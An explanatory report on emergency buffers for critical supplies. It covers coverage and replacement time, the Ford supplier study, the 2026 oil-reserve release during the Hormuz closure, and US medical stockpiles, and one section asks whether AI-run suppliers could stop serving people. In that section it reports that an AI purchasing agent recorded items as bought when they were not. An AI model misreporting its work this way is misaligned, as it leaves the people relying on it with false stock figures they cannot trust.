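# Strategic reserves, standby capacity and resilience mandates for critical supplies

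## How reserves, standby capacity and mandates protect a buyer

Governments and firms set up strategic reserves, standby capacity and resilience mandates in advance so that essential services keep going when a supply stops. A strategic reserve is a stock held for emergencies rather than ordinary trade. Standby capacity is plant, computers or staff that can start work at short notice. A resilience mandate is a legal duty to hold stock, diversify suppliers, test fallbacks or plan for the loss of a supply. Governments have used all three for decades, for goods as different as crude oil and vaccines, and the suppliers they worried about were organisations of people.

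If AI systems decided what a drug maker produced, which customers a software vendor served and where a power company sold its electricity, what would a hospital run by people need in case those suppliers stopped delivering? In late 2026 this is still a prospect, since the businesses known for handing their decisions to AI are small shops and cafés. But hospitals have long faced the risk of suppliers failing to deliver, and preparing for it depends mostly on a few quantities that any buyer can estimate.

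### What a buyer can arrange

A buffer is anything a buyer arranges in advance that lets it keep operating when a supply stops. Stock is the simplest kind. It works from the first hour, but it ties up money, may expire, and runs out. Standby capacity doesn't run out as long as it has its own inputs, but it takes time to start. It is called "warm" when someone maintains, staffs and tests it; a plant that nobody has switched on for years may not start when needed. A second supplier costs less than either, but in a wide disruption every other customer who has lost supply will be turning to it too. The remaining option is a fallback mode, a slower or simpler way of delivering the service without the missing input, such as using paper charts instead of electronic ones or doing only emergency surgery for a month.

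A mandate protects a buyer indirectly, by obliging someone else to keep a buffer. Governments use mandates because firms left alone tend to hold less stock than the public would want.

The right kind of protection depends on the input. Many drugs keep for months or years, so a hospital can stockpile them. It can store very little electricity, so it keeps a generator as standby capacity and a small stock of fuel to run it. Software that a hospital uses over the internet stops working when the vendor cuts the connection, so the hospital needs either a copy that runs on its own machines or staff who can manage without the software.

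Supplies stop for different reasons. An accident, such as a fire or a flood, disables a supplier until someone repairs the damage. A general shortage leaves all buyers competing for too little. In withholding, a supplier deliberately refuses to deliver. These differences hardly matter for much of the planning. Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) argued in *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, a study of the Ford Motor Company's suppliers, that the damage often depends on how long a disruption lasts and hardly on its cause, and that the countermeasures are often the same whatever the cause.

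The cause of a shortage matters once the buyer has to estimate how long it will last. A factory damaged by fire has a repair schedule, though it may be unreliable. A supplier that withholds goods may resume deliveries tomorrow or never, and it may consider the buyer's reserve when deciding the timing. It may also control other things the buyer needs, including inputs to the buyer's standby plant.

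### Coverage time and replacement time

Let S be the stock, d the essential use per day, and q the supply that still arrives each day. The buffer has to fill a daily gap of d − q, so the stock lasts

S / (d − q) days.

That is the coverage time. The replacement time is how long it takes to restore the supply or bring another source into full operation. The drawdown rate is the fastest rate at which the reserve can reach its users. A stock suffices if and only if the coverage time is at least as long as the replacement time and the drawdown rate is at least d − q.

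For example, a clinic that uses 100 units of a drug a day but receives only 40 during a shortage must draw the other 60 from its stock. A stock of 3,600 units lasts 60 days. If a new source needs 90 days to start delivering, the stock runs out 30 days too soon. Cutting use to 80 units a day reduces the draw to 40, and the stock then lasts exactly 90 days.

However, the clinic has to cut its use immediately. If it carries on as normal for 20 days, hoping that deliveries will resume, it uses 1,200 units. The remaining 2,400 last another 60 days at the lower rate, so it runs out on day 80. To reach day 90, it would have to use only about 74 units a day after day 20. The result depends even more on the supply that still arrives. If the other 40 units a day stop as well, the original stock lasts 36 days at the normal rate of use.

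| What happens | Daily gap | Stock of 3,600 lasts | Over a 90-day replacement time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use stays at 100, 40 still arrive | 60 | 60 days | 30 days without enough |
| Use falls to 80 immediately | 40 | 90 days | Just enough |
| Use falls to 80 after 20 days | 60, then 40 | 80 days | 10 days without enough |
| Use stays at 100, nothing arrives | 100 | 36 days | 54 days without enough |

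The drawdown condition is easy to forget because a full warehouse looks reassuring. If the clinic's depot can pack and send only 50 units a day, patients go short by 10 units a day from the first day, even with 72 days of stock in the depot.

Standby capacity reduces the stock a buyer needs. If a plant can supply 60 units a day from day 30, it closes the whole gap from then on, so the clinic needs stock for only the first 30 days. That is 1,800 units, half of what it had. This is enough only if the plant starts on time and at full output. If the plant starts 15 days late, the clinic has no stock for those 15 days, and covering the delay would have taken 2,700 units. The clinic also needs 2,700 units if the plant starts on time but makes only 45 units a day, because stock must then supply the other 15 units a day for the remaining 60 days. Spending on testing a standby plant can therefore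 replace some spending on stock.

Supply-chain research has similar measures for both quantities. Simchi-Levi and colleagues use "time to recover" for how long a supplier's site needs to return to full function, and "time to survive" for the longest a whole system can run without any loss of performance after it loses that site. Coverage time is less strict than time to survive because it counts only essential needs, so a hospital that has postponed its routine operations may still be covered even though it has lost performance.

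The Ford study shows how the measures can be used. Ford had about 4,400 direct supplier sites and up to ten tiers of suppliers between itself and its raw materials. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit a second-tier supplier and idled worldwide production of one of Ford's most profitable product lines. Managers estimated that a conventional risk analysis of the direct suppliers alone would take two or three years and be out of date by the time it was finished. The study instead used a model that did not need the probabilities of disruption. It removed one site at a time for as long as that site would take to recover, then calculated the smallest loss Ford could suffer if it moved inventory, switched sources and idled plants in the best possible way. The model's central constraint, which also applies to the clinic, is that production plus lost sales must at least equal demand over the whole disruption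 minus stock. For the clinic over 90 days, demand is 9,000 units, stock is 3,600 and continuing supply is 3,600, which leaves 1,800 units of unmet need. The loss falls to zero exactly when coverage time reaches replacement time.

Of the 4,534 sites in the model, 2,773 could fail without affecting Ford's output, while the failure of any of 408 others would do very great damage. Many suppliers had a time to survive of less than a week. The amount Ford spent with a supplier did not indicate how much harm its loss would do, and some of the worst exposures were in cheap, standard parts, including a sensor that the purchasing staff had paid little attention to. Meanwhile, Ford was monitoring more than 400 sites that posed no significant risk. A hospital that ranked its suppliers by invoice size would probably make the same mistake, monitoring the scanner manufacturer and overlooking the saline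 supplier.

Cheap but critical items are the hardest to protect. Holding extra stock conflicts with the lean methods many firms use. A buyer that spends little with a supplier has no leverage to demand a second factory, and low margins tend to leave only a few manufacturers in the market, so a second source may not exist. Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest redesigning products around standard components, so that the buyer orders enough from one supplier to have some leverage.

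Buyers have reason to doubt estimates of replacement time, because suppliers tend to be optimistic about how fast they would recover. Simchi-Levi and colleagues introduced time to survive partly to get round this problem. An error in the supplier's estimate does little harm if the system can survive far longer than the estimated recovery time, but someone has to question the estimate closely if the system can survive only a few days. Relying on backup suppliers is also risky, because a site that fails one customer has usually failed several, and they all turn to the same alternatives. When supply is being withheld, the supplier's estimate is useless, and the buyer has to plan from its own coverage time, which it can measure itself.

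The measures have had at least one public test. In February 2020, David Simchi-Levi and a colleague used them to estimate when typical companies would run out of parts from factories that the new coronavirus had closed. According to Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026), they forecast that the disruption would peak in mid-March and force thousands of American and European plants to slow or close, and press reports in the week of 16 March confirmed this. Purdue now employs Simchi-Levi, so its account is not independent, and by mid-March the virus was spreading in America and Europe, which gave factories other reasons to close. Still, the forecast gave a date weeks ahead, based on little more than inventories and shipping times.

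### Why AI-run suppliers might stop serving people

An AI-run supplier is one in which AI systems make most decisions about production, price and delivery. A company that sells AI but leaves those decisions to its managers does not count, even if its customers can lose service just as abruptly.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests why such a supplier might stop delivering to a hospital. It describes how people could lose power to AI without the sudden, hostile takeover that much writing on AI risk imagines. The paper argues that economies and states now serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. The larger reason it gives is that these institutions cannot function without people. Firms need workers and customers with wages to spend, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence is easy to overlook because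 nobody has ever seen a society without it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of national output, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% of it for more than a century. In the paper's example, people can reliably buy a cup of coffee because they have money, which they have mainly because they can do useful work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, competition pushes firms to hand over tasks to it, then decisions, and firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that don't. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and household demand shrinks with them.

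Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways this could end. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people remain well off in absolute terms through investments or state payments but have less and less say over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain necessities even though the economy is rich. AI-run activity outbids them for land, energy and raw materials, and markets shift away from resource-intensive goods that only humans want. Prices rise first, and goods become unavailable later. The paper draws on Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's idea of a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with one another and have no commercial reason to look after human well-being.

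Hospitals would be affected early if this happened, because they need a lot of energy and manufactured goods and treat only humans. A power company whose AI systems turned down a hospital's contract because a data centre offered more would be withholding in the sense used here, even without malice. Stock can cover a gap until a supply returns, but if the supply is not coming back, the stock has to last until another source is built. If nobody builds one, no stock is large enough. The clinic's 3,600 units would give it 60 days to find a permanent source of 60 units a day.

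The argument has several weaknesses, the most important of which is that an AI-run supplier has the same reason as any other firm to sell to hospitals, as long as they or the governments that fund them can pay. The extreme outcome therefore requires people to lose their purchasing power as well as their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution could prevent that for a time, but reply that it shifts the burden onto the state, which would by then draw its revenue from AI and have less need of its citizens. They point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can be less responsive. The analogy is reasonable, but oil states provide only indirect evidence about AI, and the worst case still requires the economy and the state to fail people together.

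Another objection, from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that gradual scenarios take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. A long stall in AI would indeed delay the displacement of workers, but it would not restore the skills and suppliers that firms had already let go. Kulveit and colleagues expect some of that loss to come early, because firms and individuals stop investing in human abilities as soon as they expect machines to take over the work. This early loss matters more to a buyer than the eventual outcome, because much standby capacity and every manual fallback consist of those abilities.

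If suppliers together refused to sell overnight, a buyer's protection would depend on how much it had in store and how fast that stock could reach the wards. Prices would give years of warning of a slow withdrawal, and protection would then depend on whether anyone had maintained an alternative in the meantime.

### How far AI runs firms in late 2026

The nearest thing to an AI-run supplier is a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a safety startup, signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. The shop has made sales but no profit. In August, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23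 shifts, but only after Andon Labs told it to look up an attendance policy that it had written and lost track of. People at Andon Labs, which is the legal employer, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is not among the strongest models of late 2026, so its lapses are poor evidence of what a newer system would do.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a trial in which about 25 journalists sent dozens of purchasing requests at the same time to an AI agent from Andon Labs. The agent lost several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and then ordered everything in a rush the night before the event. The goods barely arrived in time. For a hospital, the false records would be the most worrying failure, because wrong stock figures make the calculated coverage time wrong too. Lukas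 Petersson, the company's co-founder, guesses that AI could fully replace the people in a vending business now, in a retailer like Walmart in perhaps two years and in health care in perhaps five. He offered these as rough estimates, and he has a commercial interest in the idea.

Skyfall AI, another startup, wants to go further. In July it announced that it would buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its system run much of it, from pricing to finance, according to *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026). This was only a plan, and the business would be small compared with the firms that supply hospitals.

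Ordinary use of AI is far more common and growing quickly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page on the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share was 24.6% by early October, and 27.6% in health care and social assistance. Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that it had reached 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees. These figures can't be compared with those from before November 2025, when the Bureau broadened its question to cover any business function.

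A business can use AI without letting it run the business. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a special supplement to the Census survey, found that 57% of the firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 did so in three functions or fewer. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found a much higher rate of use, 69% of firms. Yet nine in ten of those executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, and their own use averaged an hour and a half a week. Fortune (2025) reported a mid-2025 poll of 603 business and technology leaders, paid for by two companies that sell automation and cloud services, in which only 6% of companies fully trusted AI agents to run core processes on their own. That figure is now well over a year old,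 and agents have improved a good deal since.

Kulveit and colleagues proposed a more direct measure, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. None of these surveys measured it, so the share of the economy that AI already runs is unknown, though the visible cases suggest it is tiny. For now, the evidence on how well buffers work when a supplier stops delivering comes from human-run suppliers, and the largest body of it concerns oil.

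## Oil reserves and the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz

Oil importers have kept emergency stocks under common rules since 1974, when industrialised countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in response to the 1973 Arab oil embargo. The agency's members, now 32, have released stocks together six times. The sixth release, in 2026, was by far the largest. It followed a war that closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had been leaving the Persian Gulf.

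### The 90-day rule and who holds the oil

An IEA member must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports in the previous year. The 90 days assume the worst case, in which all imports stop and use stays the same. If only a third of imports stopped, the stock would last 270 days. Net exporters, such as the United States and Canada, don't have to hold any stocks under the rule. The rule sets the size of the stock but no minimum speed of delivery.

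Some governments own emergency oil, while others oblige oil companies to hold more than they need for trade. According to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for March, governments in the industrialised countries held 1.25 billion barrels for emergencies that month, and companies held another 600 million under obligation. A government releases its own oil by selling or lending it. It releases obliged stocks by lowering the obligation, which lets companies sell the difference. Obliged stocks cost the treasury little, because companies pay for the storage and recover the cost from their customers, but the government has less control over when the oil moves.

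Members can also ask or order people to use less oil, as the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* explains. Like the clinic's early cut in use, this makes a stock last longer.

### Salt caverns, sales and loans

The US Strategic Petroleum Reserve held about a third of the IEA members' government stocks before the war. According to Energy Factbook's *U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026), which compiles official data, the reserve stores crude oil in salt caverns at four sites in Texas and Louisiana and has an authorised capacity of 714 million barrels. Congress created it in 1975, and filling it took more than 30 years. To empty a cavern, operators pump water in at the bottom, and the lighter oil rises out at the top. The whole reserve is designed to release up to 4.4 million barrels a day, but the rate falls as individual caverns run dry. The first oil reaches the market about 13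 days after a presidential order.

For decades the US government hardly used its Strategic Petroleum Reserve. It sold about 17 million barrels during the 1991 Gulf War and 11 million after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Biden authorised the sale of 180 million barrels.

A sale brings in cash, but Congress then has to provide money to buy the oil back. In 2026 the government instead chose exchanges, in which a company borrows crude and later returns the same amount plus extra oil as a premium. The Department of Energy's *The United States Energy Department Continues Execution of Strategic Reserve Release Commitments* (2026) puts the premium on that year's earlier exchanges at 25%.

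Companies accept such terms when they expect prices to fall. If crude costs $110 a barrel, a refiner that borrows 100 barrels avoids spending $11,000. If the price has dropped to $80 when the loan is due, the refiner buys the 125 barrels it owes for $10,000 and is $1,000 ahead. It breaks even at $88. If crude still costs $110, returning the oil costs $13,750. A government would therefore struggle to lend on terms this favorable to itself in a crisis that traders expected to last.

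Exchanges can also be small. In October 2026, the department lent up to 400,000 barrels to a single Louisiana refinery whose deliveries had failed, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Authorizes Strategic Petroleum Reserve Exchange to Support Fuel Supply Stability* (2026).

The exchanges cost taxpayers no money, as the Energy Department says, but they leave the country with a smaller reserve until the oil comes back.

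### From the first strikes to a partial recovery

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February. Tankers almost stopped using the strait, and by mid-March exports through it were below 10% of their pre-war level, according to Fuel Oil News' *IEA Countries to Release Oil Amid Middle East Conflict* (2026). Gulf producers ran out of storage, so they cut output by at least 10 million barrels a day. Brent crude rose close to $120 a barrel before falling to about $92.

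On 11 March the IEA's members agreed unanimously to release 400 million barrels. Four days later, the IEA (2026) published the first commitments by region.

| Region | Government stocks (million barrels) | Obliged industry stocks (million barrels) | Extra production (million barrels) | Share that was crude | Available from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 172.2 | None | 23.6 | 100% | End of March |
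| Asia Oceania | 66.8 | 41.8 | None | 60% | Immediately |
| Europe | 32.7 | 74.8 | None | 32% | End of March |

A later country list from the IEA (2026) raised the total to 426 million barrels. About 28 million of that was additional production in Canada and Mexico, so the members had pledged just under 400 million from stock. Britain, Italy and Spain relied entirely on stocks that industry is obliged to hold, Germany and the United States entirely on public stocks, and Japan on both.

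Members took much longer to deliver the oil than the headline pledge suggested. By mid-May they had released about 164 million barrels, according to Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace*. Government stocks supplied 2.5 million barrels a day in May, 1.5 million in June and only 750,000 in July, as the Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA: Emergency reserve withdrawals slow* reported, and more than 100 million barrels of the pledge had still not reached the market.

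Part of the slowdown was justified. MarineLink's *IEA Expects Gradual Hormuz Recovery, Oversupplied Market in 2027* (2026) reports that the United States and Iran agreed in June to end the war and reopen the strait. Stranded tankers rushed out, and the IEA's July *Oil Market Report* (2026) shows Gulf exports recovering to 16.1 million barrels a day in June, compared with 24 million before the war. North Sea Dated, a benchmark for physical cargoes of crude, fell to $68, slightly below its pre-war price.

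The ceasefire broke down on 7 and 8 July. Loadings in the Gulf had reached 20 million barrels a day at the start of the month but later fell to around 12 million, according to the IEA's August *Oil Market Report* (2026). Crude was back at $105 by 23 July and peaked at $136 in October.

By then exports were recovering again, although the war was unresolved. gCaptain's *World Oil Market is Returning to Surplus as Gulf Exports Recover* (2026) attributes this to workarounds such as "dark crossings", in which tankers switch off their tracking signals to avoid attack. Gulf exports averaged 18.4 million barrels a day in October, 26% below the pre-war level, while ship traffic through the strait was still about 65% below normal in November (Schuler, *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*, 2026). The recovery may not have lasted. PressTV's *Hormuz oil flows plunge nearly 50% below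 pre-war levels* (2026) cites a tracker that showed flows through the strait falling from about 13 million barrels a day in late October to 8 million by 15 November. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster, so this is weak evidence, but Schuler reports that UK Maritime Trade Operations, which monitors shipping in the region, documented seven attacks on tankers in a single reporting period that month.

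### How long 400 million barrels could last

About 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through Hormuz before the war. Losing 90% of that leaves a gap of 18 million barrels a day, which the release of 400 million barrels would fill for about 22 days. This calculation overstates the gap, so it makes the release look less useful than it is.

Some of the oil went out by other routes. Saudi Arabia can send crude by pipeline to its west coast, the United Arab Emirates can load ships at Fujairah, outside the strait, and Iraq has a pipeline to Turkey. The IEA's April *Oil Market Report* (2026) shows exports by these routes rising from less than 4 million barrels a day to 7.2 million. The net loss of exports was then a little over 13 million barrels a day, which the release would cover for about 31 days.

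Crude exports from the Atlantic basin also helped, rising by 3.5 million barrels a day between February and the spring, according to the IEA's May *Oil Market Report* (2026). The market had been in surplus when the war began, and buyers cut their imports, with China's falling by 3.6 million barrels a day. Stocks fell by the amount of the shortfall that remained.

| What counts as the gap | Million barrels a day | 400 million barrels would last |
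|---|---|---|
| Exports through Hormuz, with no other route | 18 | 22 days |
| Gulf exports after bypass routes, early April | 13 | 31 days |
| Fall in stocks outside the Gulf, March | 6.6 | 61 days |
| Fall in world stocks, March and April | 4 | 100 days |
| Fall in world stocks, March to July | 2.7 | 148 days |

World stocks fell more slowly than stocks outside the Gulf because oil was piling up in the Gulf, where importers could not reach it. The 61-day figure for March is therefore more useful to importers.

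The later rows also overstate coverage times, since the gap narrowed partly because some people's essential needs went unmet. World demand in the second quarter was 4.9 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, and much of that reduction was involuntary. Asian chemical plants ran out of feedstock, airlines cancelled flights, and households that cook with bottled gas went short.

The drawdown rate limited the response more than the size of the stocks did. Emergency stocks totalled 1.85 billion barrels, enough to cover the loss of 13 million barrels a day for about 142 days, but nobody could have delivered them that fast. In March, analysts quoted in IENE's *IEA Tackles Iran War Oil Price Spikes with Record Stocks Release Plan* warned that the daily pace would matter at least as much as the total, since even 100 million barrels in a month would be only 3.3 million a day. The United States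 planned to deliver its 172 million barrels over about 120 days, or 1.4 million a day, a third of its reserve's design maximum. In May, government stocks supplied 2.5 million barrels a day, less than a fifth of the output that Gulf producers had shut in.

Refined fuel ran short separately, because the United States released only crude, which must be refined before it can run a hospital's diesel generator. Refineries in the Gulf were shut or cut off, Ukrainian attacks had damaged Russian ones, and others could not make up the difference. In mid-November European diesel still cost nearly $180 a barrel, about 77% more than before the war, although crude had fallen to around $93. The IEA's members therefore scheduled the last 71 million barrels of the release for delivery by the end of February 2027, including 15 million barrels of diesel. Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus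 in Q4* (2026) reports the agency's view that emergency diesel is a temporary measure until refineries recover. European governments, which hold much of their stock as finished fuel, were in principle better prepared for this shortage, but in September the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, complained that several of them had released only a fraction of what they had pledged.

### What a release does to the price

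Comparing prices before and after a release is a poor way to measure its effect, because governments release oil when other events are already moving prices. Crude rose from about $92 in mid-March to a high of $144 in April, after the largest release in history had begun. The release did not cause that rise. Prices might have gone higher without it, and estimating its effect means estimating how much higher.

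The usual method starts from elasticities, which measure how much demand and supply respond to price. The effect is roughly

price reduction (%) = oil released as a share of world use (%) / (demand elasticity + supply elasticity).

Both elasticities are small over a few months, since drivers still have to get to work and new wells take time to drill. A small change in quantity therefore moves the price a lot.

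In July 2022 the US Treasury used published elasticities to estimate that the release of reserve oil by the United States and its partners that year had lowered the price of petrol by 17 to 42 cents a gallon. At 42 gallons to a barrel, that is about $7 to $18 a barrel if the saving on crude passed fully to drivers. The Treasury was part of the administration that had ordered the US sale, but the range is plausible for an extra supply of a little over 1% of world use.

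The same method gives a rough estimate for 2026. In May, government stocks supplied 2.5 million barrels a day, about 2.5% of world demand, and crude cost around $110. If the two elasticities add up to 0.1, the release was holding the price down by about 25%, or $28. If they add up to 0.3, it was holding the price down by about 8%, or $9. By July the flow had fallen to 750,000 barrels a day, which would have held the price down by between $2 and $7.

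Events in 2026 give some support to the lower elasticity, and so to the larger effect. In the second quarter, demand was about 5% lower than a year earlier and crude cost roughly 50% more than before the war, which implies a demand elasticity of about 0.1. Some of the fall in demand was unrelated to price, so the true response was probably weaker, but supply outside the Gulf was growing, which pushes the estimate back up.

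Economists disagree most about how private traders respond to a release. If traders put half the released oil into their own tanks, the release has half the effect on the price. Traders may also hold less stock in ordinary times because they expect the government to step in, in which case part of the public reserve only replaces stock they would otherwise have held. Exchanges also give traders a reason to keep oil now, because someone must later buy a barrel to replace each one borrowed, which tends to support future prices.

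Whatever the exact size of the release's effect on prices, traffic through the strait had a larger one. Crude fell by $31 in June as tankers began to leave the Gulf, and rose by more than $25 in July when the ceasefire failed. The IEA had called its release a "stop-gap" from the start.

### Emptying the American reserve, and the trouble with refilling it

The US Strategic Petroleum Reserve held 415.4 million barrels on 27 February 2026, the day before the war began. It had fallen to about 285 million by mid-September, then barely changed for six weeks. At the end of October the government announced the last loan in the American share of the release, about 40 million barrels, as BNN Bloomberg's *Oil stocks in U.S. strategic petroleum reserve lowest since 1982* (2026) reports. Deliveries were due in November and December, so the release, planned for 120 days, would take more than nine months.

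On 27 November the reserve held 270.458 million barrels, according to Jeles (2026), in *US strategic petroleum reserve nears 1982 record low amid global oil-market pressures*. That is 38% of capacity. Raw Story's *Trump drains emergency stockpile as experts shoot down his 'for nothing' fix* (2026) gives the record low as 270.455 million, from August 1982, when the government was still filling the caverns for the first time. The November level was about 3,000 barrels above that record, with more deliveries to come.

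Much of the missing oil should return without new spending. If companies borrow the full 172 million barrels and return them with a 25% premium, the reserve gains 43 million barrels and ends at about 458 million. That is more than it held before the war, but only 64% of capacity. The calculation assumes the last borrowers accepted the same premium as the earlier ones and the government does not need the oil again before it is due.

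Energy Factbook estimates that filling all the empty space in the reserve would cost about $36 billion at August prices. Congress has provided about $170 million since 2025, enough to buy roughly 2 million barrels at those prices. In August President Trump said that Venezuelan oil would refill the reserve, and Raw Story reports that experts rejected his idea of doing it "for nothing".

Buying would also push up the price the government is trying to keep down, so it makes sense to wait for a surplus. In November the IEA forecast a surplus of about 3.8 million barrels a day for 2027, which would make refilling much easier. But its forecasts have changed with the war all year. World stocks had also fallen by 410 million barrels by the end of July, and other governments and companies will want to replace or enlarge theirs at the same time as the United States.

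### Managing prices or meeting an emergency

Critics have long accused presidents of using the reserve to lower petrol prices for political gain. Republicans accused Biden of this in 2022, when his sale ran through the months before the midterm elections. The 2026 release is open to the same suspicion, because it was explicitly intended to restrain fuel prices and midterms fell on 3 November that year.

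The timing of the American deliveries does not fit the charge well. A government trying to please drivers before the vote would have drawn down the reserve fastest in September and October, but the reserve fell by only about 3 million barrels between mid-September and late October, while crude was rising toward $136. The last loan came days before the election, for delivery afterward. This does not clear the administration entirely, because an announcement can lower prices before any oil moves. But the reserve exists to cover losses of supply, and this one was the largest on record.

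The case for using reserves early is that a disruption does much of its damage in the first weeks, before other producers and shippers adapt. High prices also direct scarce oil to whoever can pay, and ability to pay is seldom a good guide to essential need. A barrel delivered in April replaced one that cost more than $120, but by early July a barrel was worth $68. If the June ceasefire had held, a government that had held back its oil would have missed the period when it was most useful.

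The ceasefire did not hold, and by October oil kept back in April would have been useful. Nobody could have known this in March. A government that doesn't know how long a closure will last has reason to release oil quickly at first, when the loss is certain, and to slow down if supply starts to return. The IEA's members broadly did this. They faced a harder decision in July, when the strait closed again, and they did not speed up releases.

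Between 2017 and 2023 the American government sold about 140 million barrels from its reserve because Congress had required or approved the sales in budget and spending laws. These sales were the clearest political use of the reserve, and they had nothing to do with petrol prices. They removed almost as much oil as the reserve lost during the first nine months of the Hormuz crisis.

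## Medical stockpiles before and after COVID-19

Medical supplies expire, unlike crude oil, which keeps for decades in a salt cavern, so a government must keep buying them to maintain a full stockpile. The United States had stopped doing this for masks before COVID-19, and over two weeks in March 2020 its Strategic National Stockpile sent out nearly all its protective equipment.

### What the US stockpile holds and who chooses it

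Congress first paid for a national stock of medicines in 1998, to prepare for chemical and biological attacks. The stockpile now holds antibiotics, vaccines, antidotes, burn dressings, protective equipment and ventilators, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. These goods supplement what states and hospitals have. Some, such as botulism antitoxin, have no commercial source.

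Hospitals generally request stockpile supplies through their state health department, which passes the request to the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS decides what to send, and stockpile staff ship the goods to the state, which passes them on. For an attack with an unknown agent, the stockpile keeps ready-packed containers around the country that can go out while staff prepare a more specific shipment. For an influenza pandemic, the plan is to divide stock among the states by population and ship it in three phases over 28 days. GAO's audit *Public Health Preparedness* (2024) found that states, localities and tribes were unsure how to request supplies, and from whom, during COVID-19 and the mpox outbreak.

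An interagency group of experts used to review the stockpile's contents every year. They scored each product on how critical it was, how many threats it could address, how well it worked, and how easy it was to maintain and use. The budget process starts three years ahead, so the 2016 review guided purchases for 2019. HHS then began reorganising the group, which did not meet from 2018 to 2020. Nobody completed a review for three years, and staff kept basing purchases largely on the 2016 recommendations.

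Those purchases were mostly to prepare for rare attacks. In fiscal years 2015 to 2021, HHS committed about $4.8 billion to products for the stockpile, excluding pandemic relief money. About three-quarters went to products for anthrax and smallpox, while $6 million, or 0.1%, went to protective equipment.

The officials in charge gave priority to products that nobody could buy on the open market in an emergency and left the rest to ordinary commerce. A hospital can normally buy more masks from a wholesaler, but not smallpox vaccine. Four anthrax and smallpox products, for which the government is the main customer, took $1.7 billion of the total. One aim of the 2016 review was to keep their production lines active, so the money paid for standby capacity as well as stock.

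The rule fails for goods that everyone needs at once. In a pandemic, hospitals in every country use more masks at the same time, so the market runs out just when the stockpile is supposed to supplement it. The government had warning of this from Crimson Contagion, an exercise it held in August 2019 to simulate an influenza pandemic. The exercise showed that the world's factories could not meet American demand for protective equipment and that other countries would keep their supplies for their own citizens. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023) notes that the report on the exercise came out in January 2020, too late for anyone to act on it.

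A larger budget would have made it easier to choose what to buy. One official told GAO that buying every recommended quantity would cost billions of dollars a year more than the stockpile received, which was $845 million in 2022. The administration's requests also limited funding, since Congress met or exceeded them in most years from 2009. Until October 2018 the stockpile belonged to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and its staff told the Office of Inspector General that they could not request more money without taking it from other CDC programmes.

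### How the masks ran out

The shortage began with the response to the H1N1 influenza outbreak in April 2009, when the CDC sent out a quarter of the stockpile's influenza supplies, including 11 million courses of antiviral drugs and 39 million masks, respirators, gowns and gloves. GAO found in its review of the response that nearly every state and territory had its share within seven days.

Some of the equipment was hard to use. An N95 respirator, a mask that filters out most airborne particles, works properly only if it seals against the face, so hospitals test the fit of each model on each wearer. The stockpile had bought whatever models were available, and many were unfamiliar to the hospitals that received them. Other supplies went unused, and a year later some states were still paying to store them because the federal government had no plan for taking them back.

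The US stockpile gave out 85 million N95s during the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. Emergency funding had paid for the equipment, and in mid-2009 the manufacturers' trade group called for immediate restocking. The group had a commercial interest in restocking, but it was right. The regular budget, about $600 million a year, went first to lifesaving drugs and equipment, as The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020) reports. Australia made the same mistake, letting its reserve fall from 40 million masks in 2009 to 12 million in January 2020, according to *At the Epicenter of COVID-19*, a paper on medical supply chain failures.

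The size of the gap was known years before COVID-19. In 2015 a CDC model estimated that the United States would need 1.7 to 7.3 billion disposable respirators in a severe respiratory pandemic, more than 30 times what it held, according to *Development, manufacturing, and preliminary validation of a reusable half-face respirator*. Both the Obama and Trump administrations had years to replace the masks, but from 2015 to 2019 HHS made no commitment above $1 million for protective equipment for the stockpile.

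In December 2019 the stockpile held 12.6 million N95s. Most of its protective equipment dated from the H1N1 pandemic, so age was also a problem. The Daily Wire, a partisan outlet, reported in *Obama Admin Allegedly Depleted Federal Stockpile Of N95 Masks, Never Replaced* that the health secretary, Alex Azar, told Congress another 5 million N95s might have expired. By April 2020 the government was considering whether to release expired respirators, and federal researchers had tested stored ones from ten sites, according to AIHA's *NIOSH Study of Stockpiled Respirators May Inform Decisions to Release Expired N95s* (2020).

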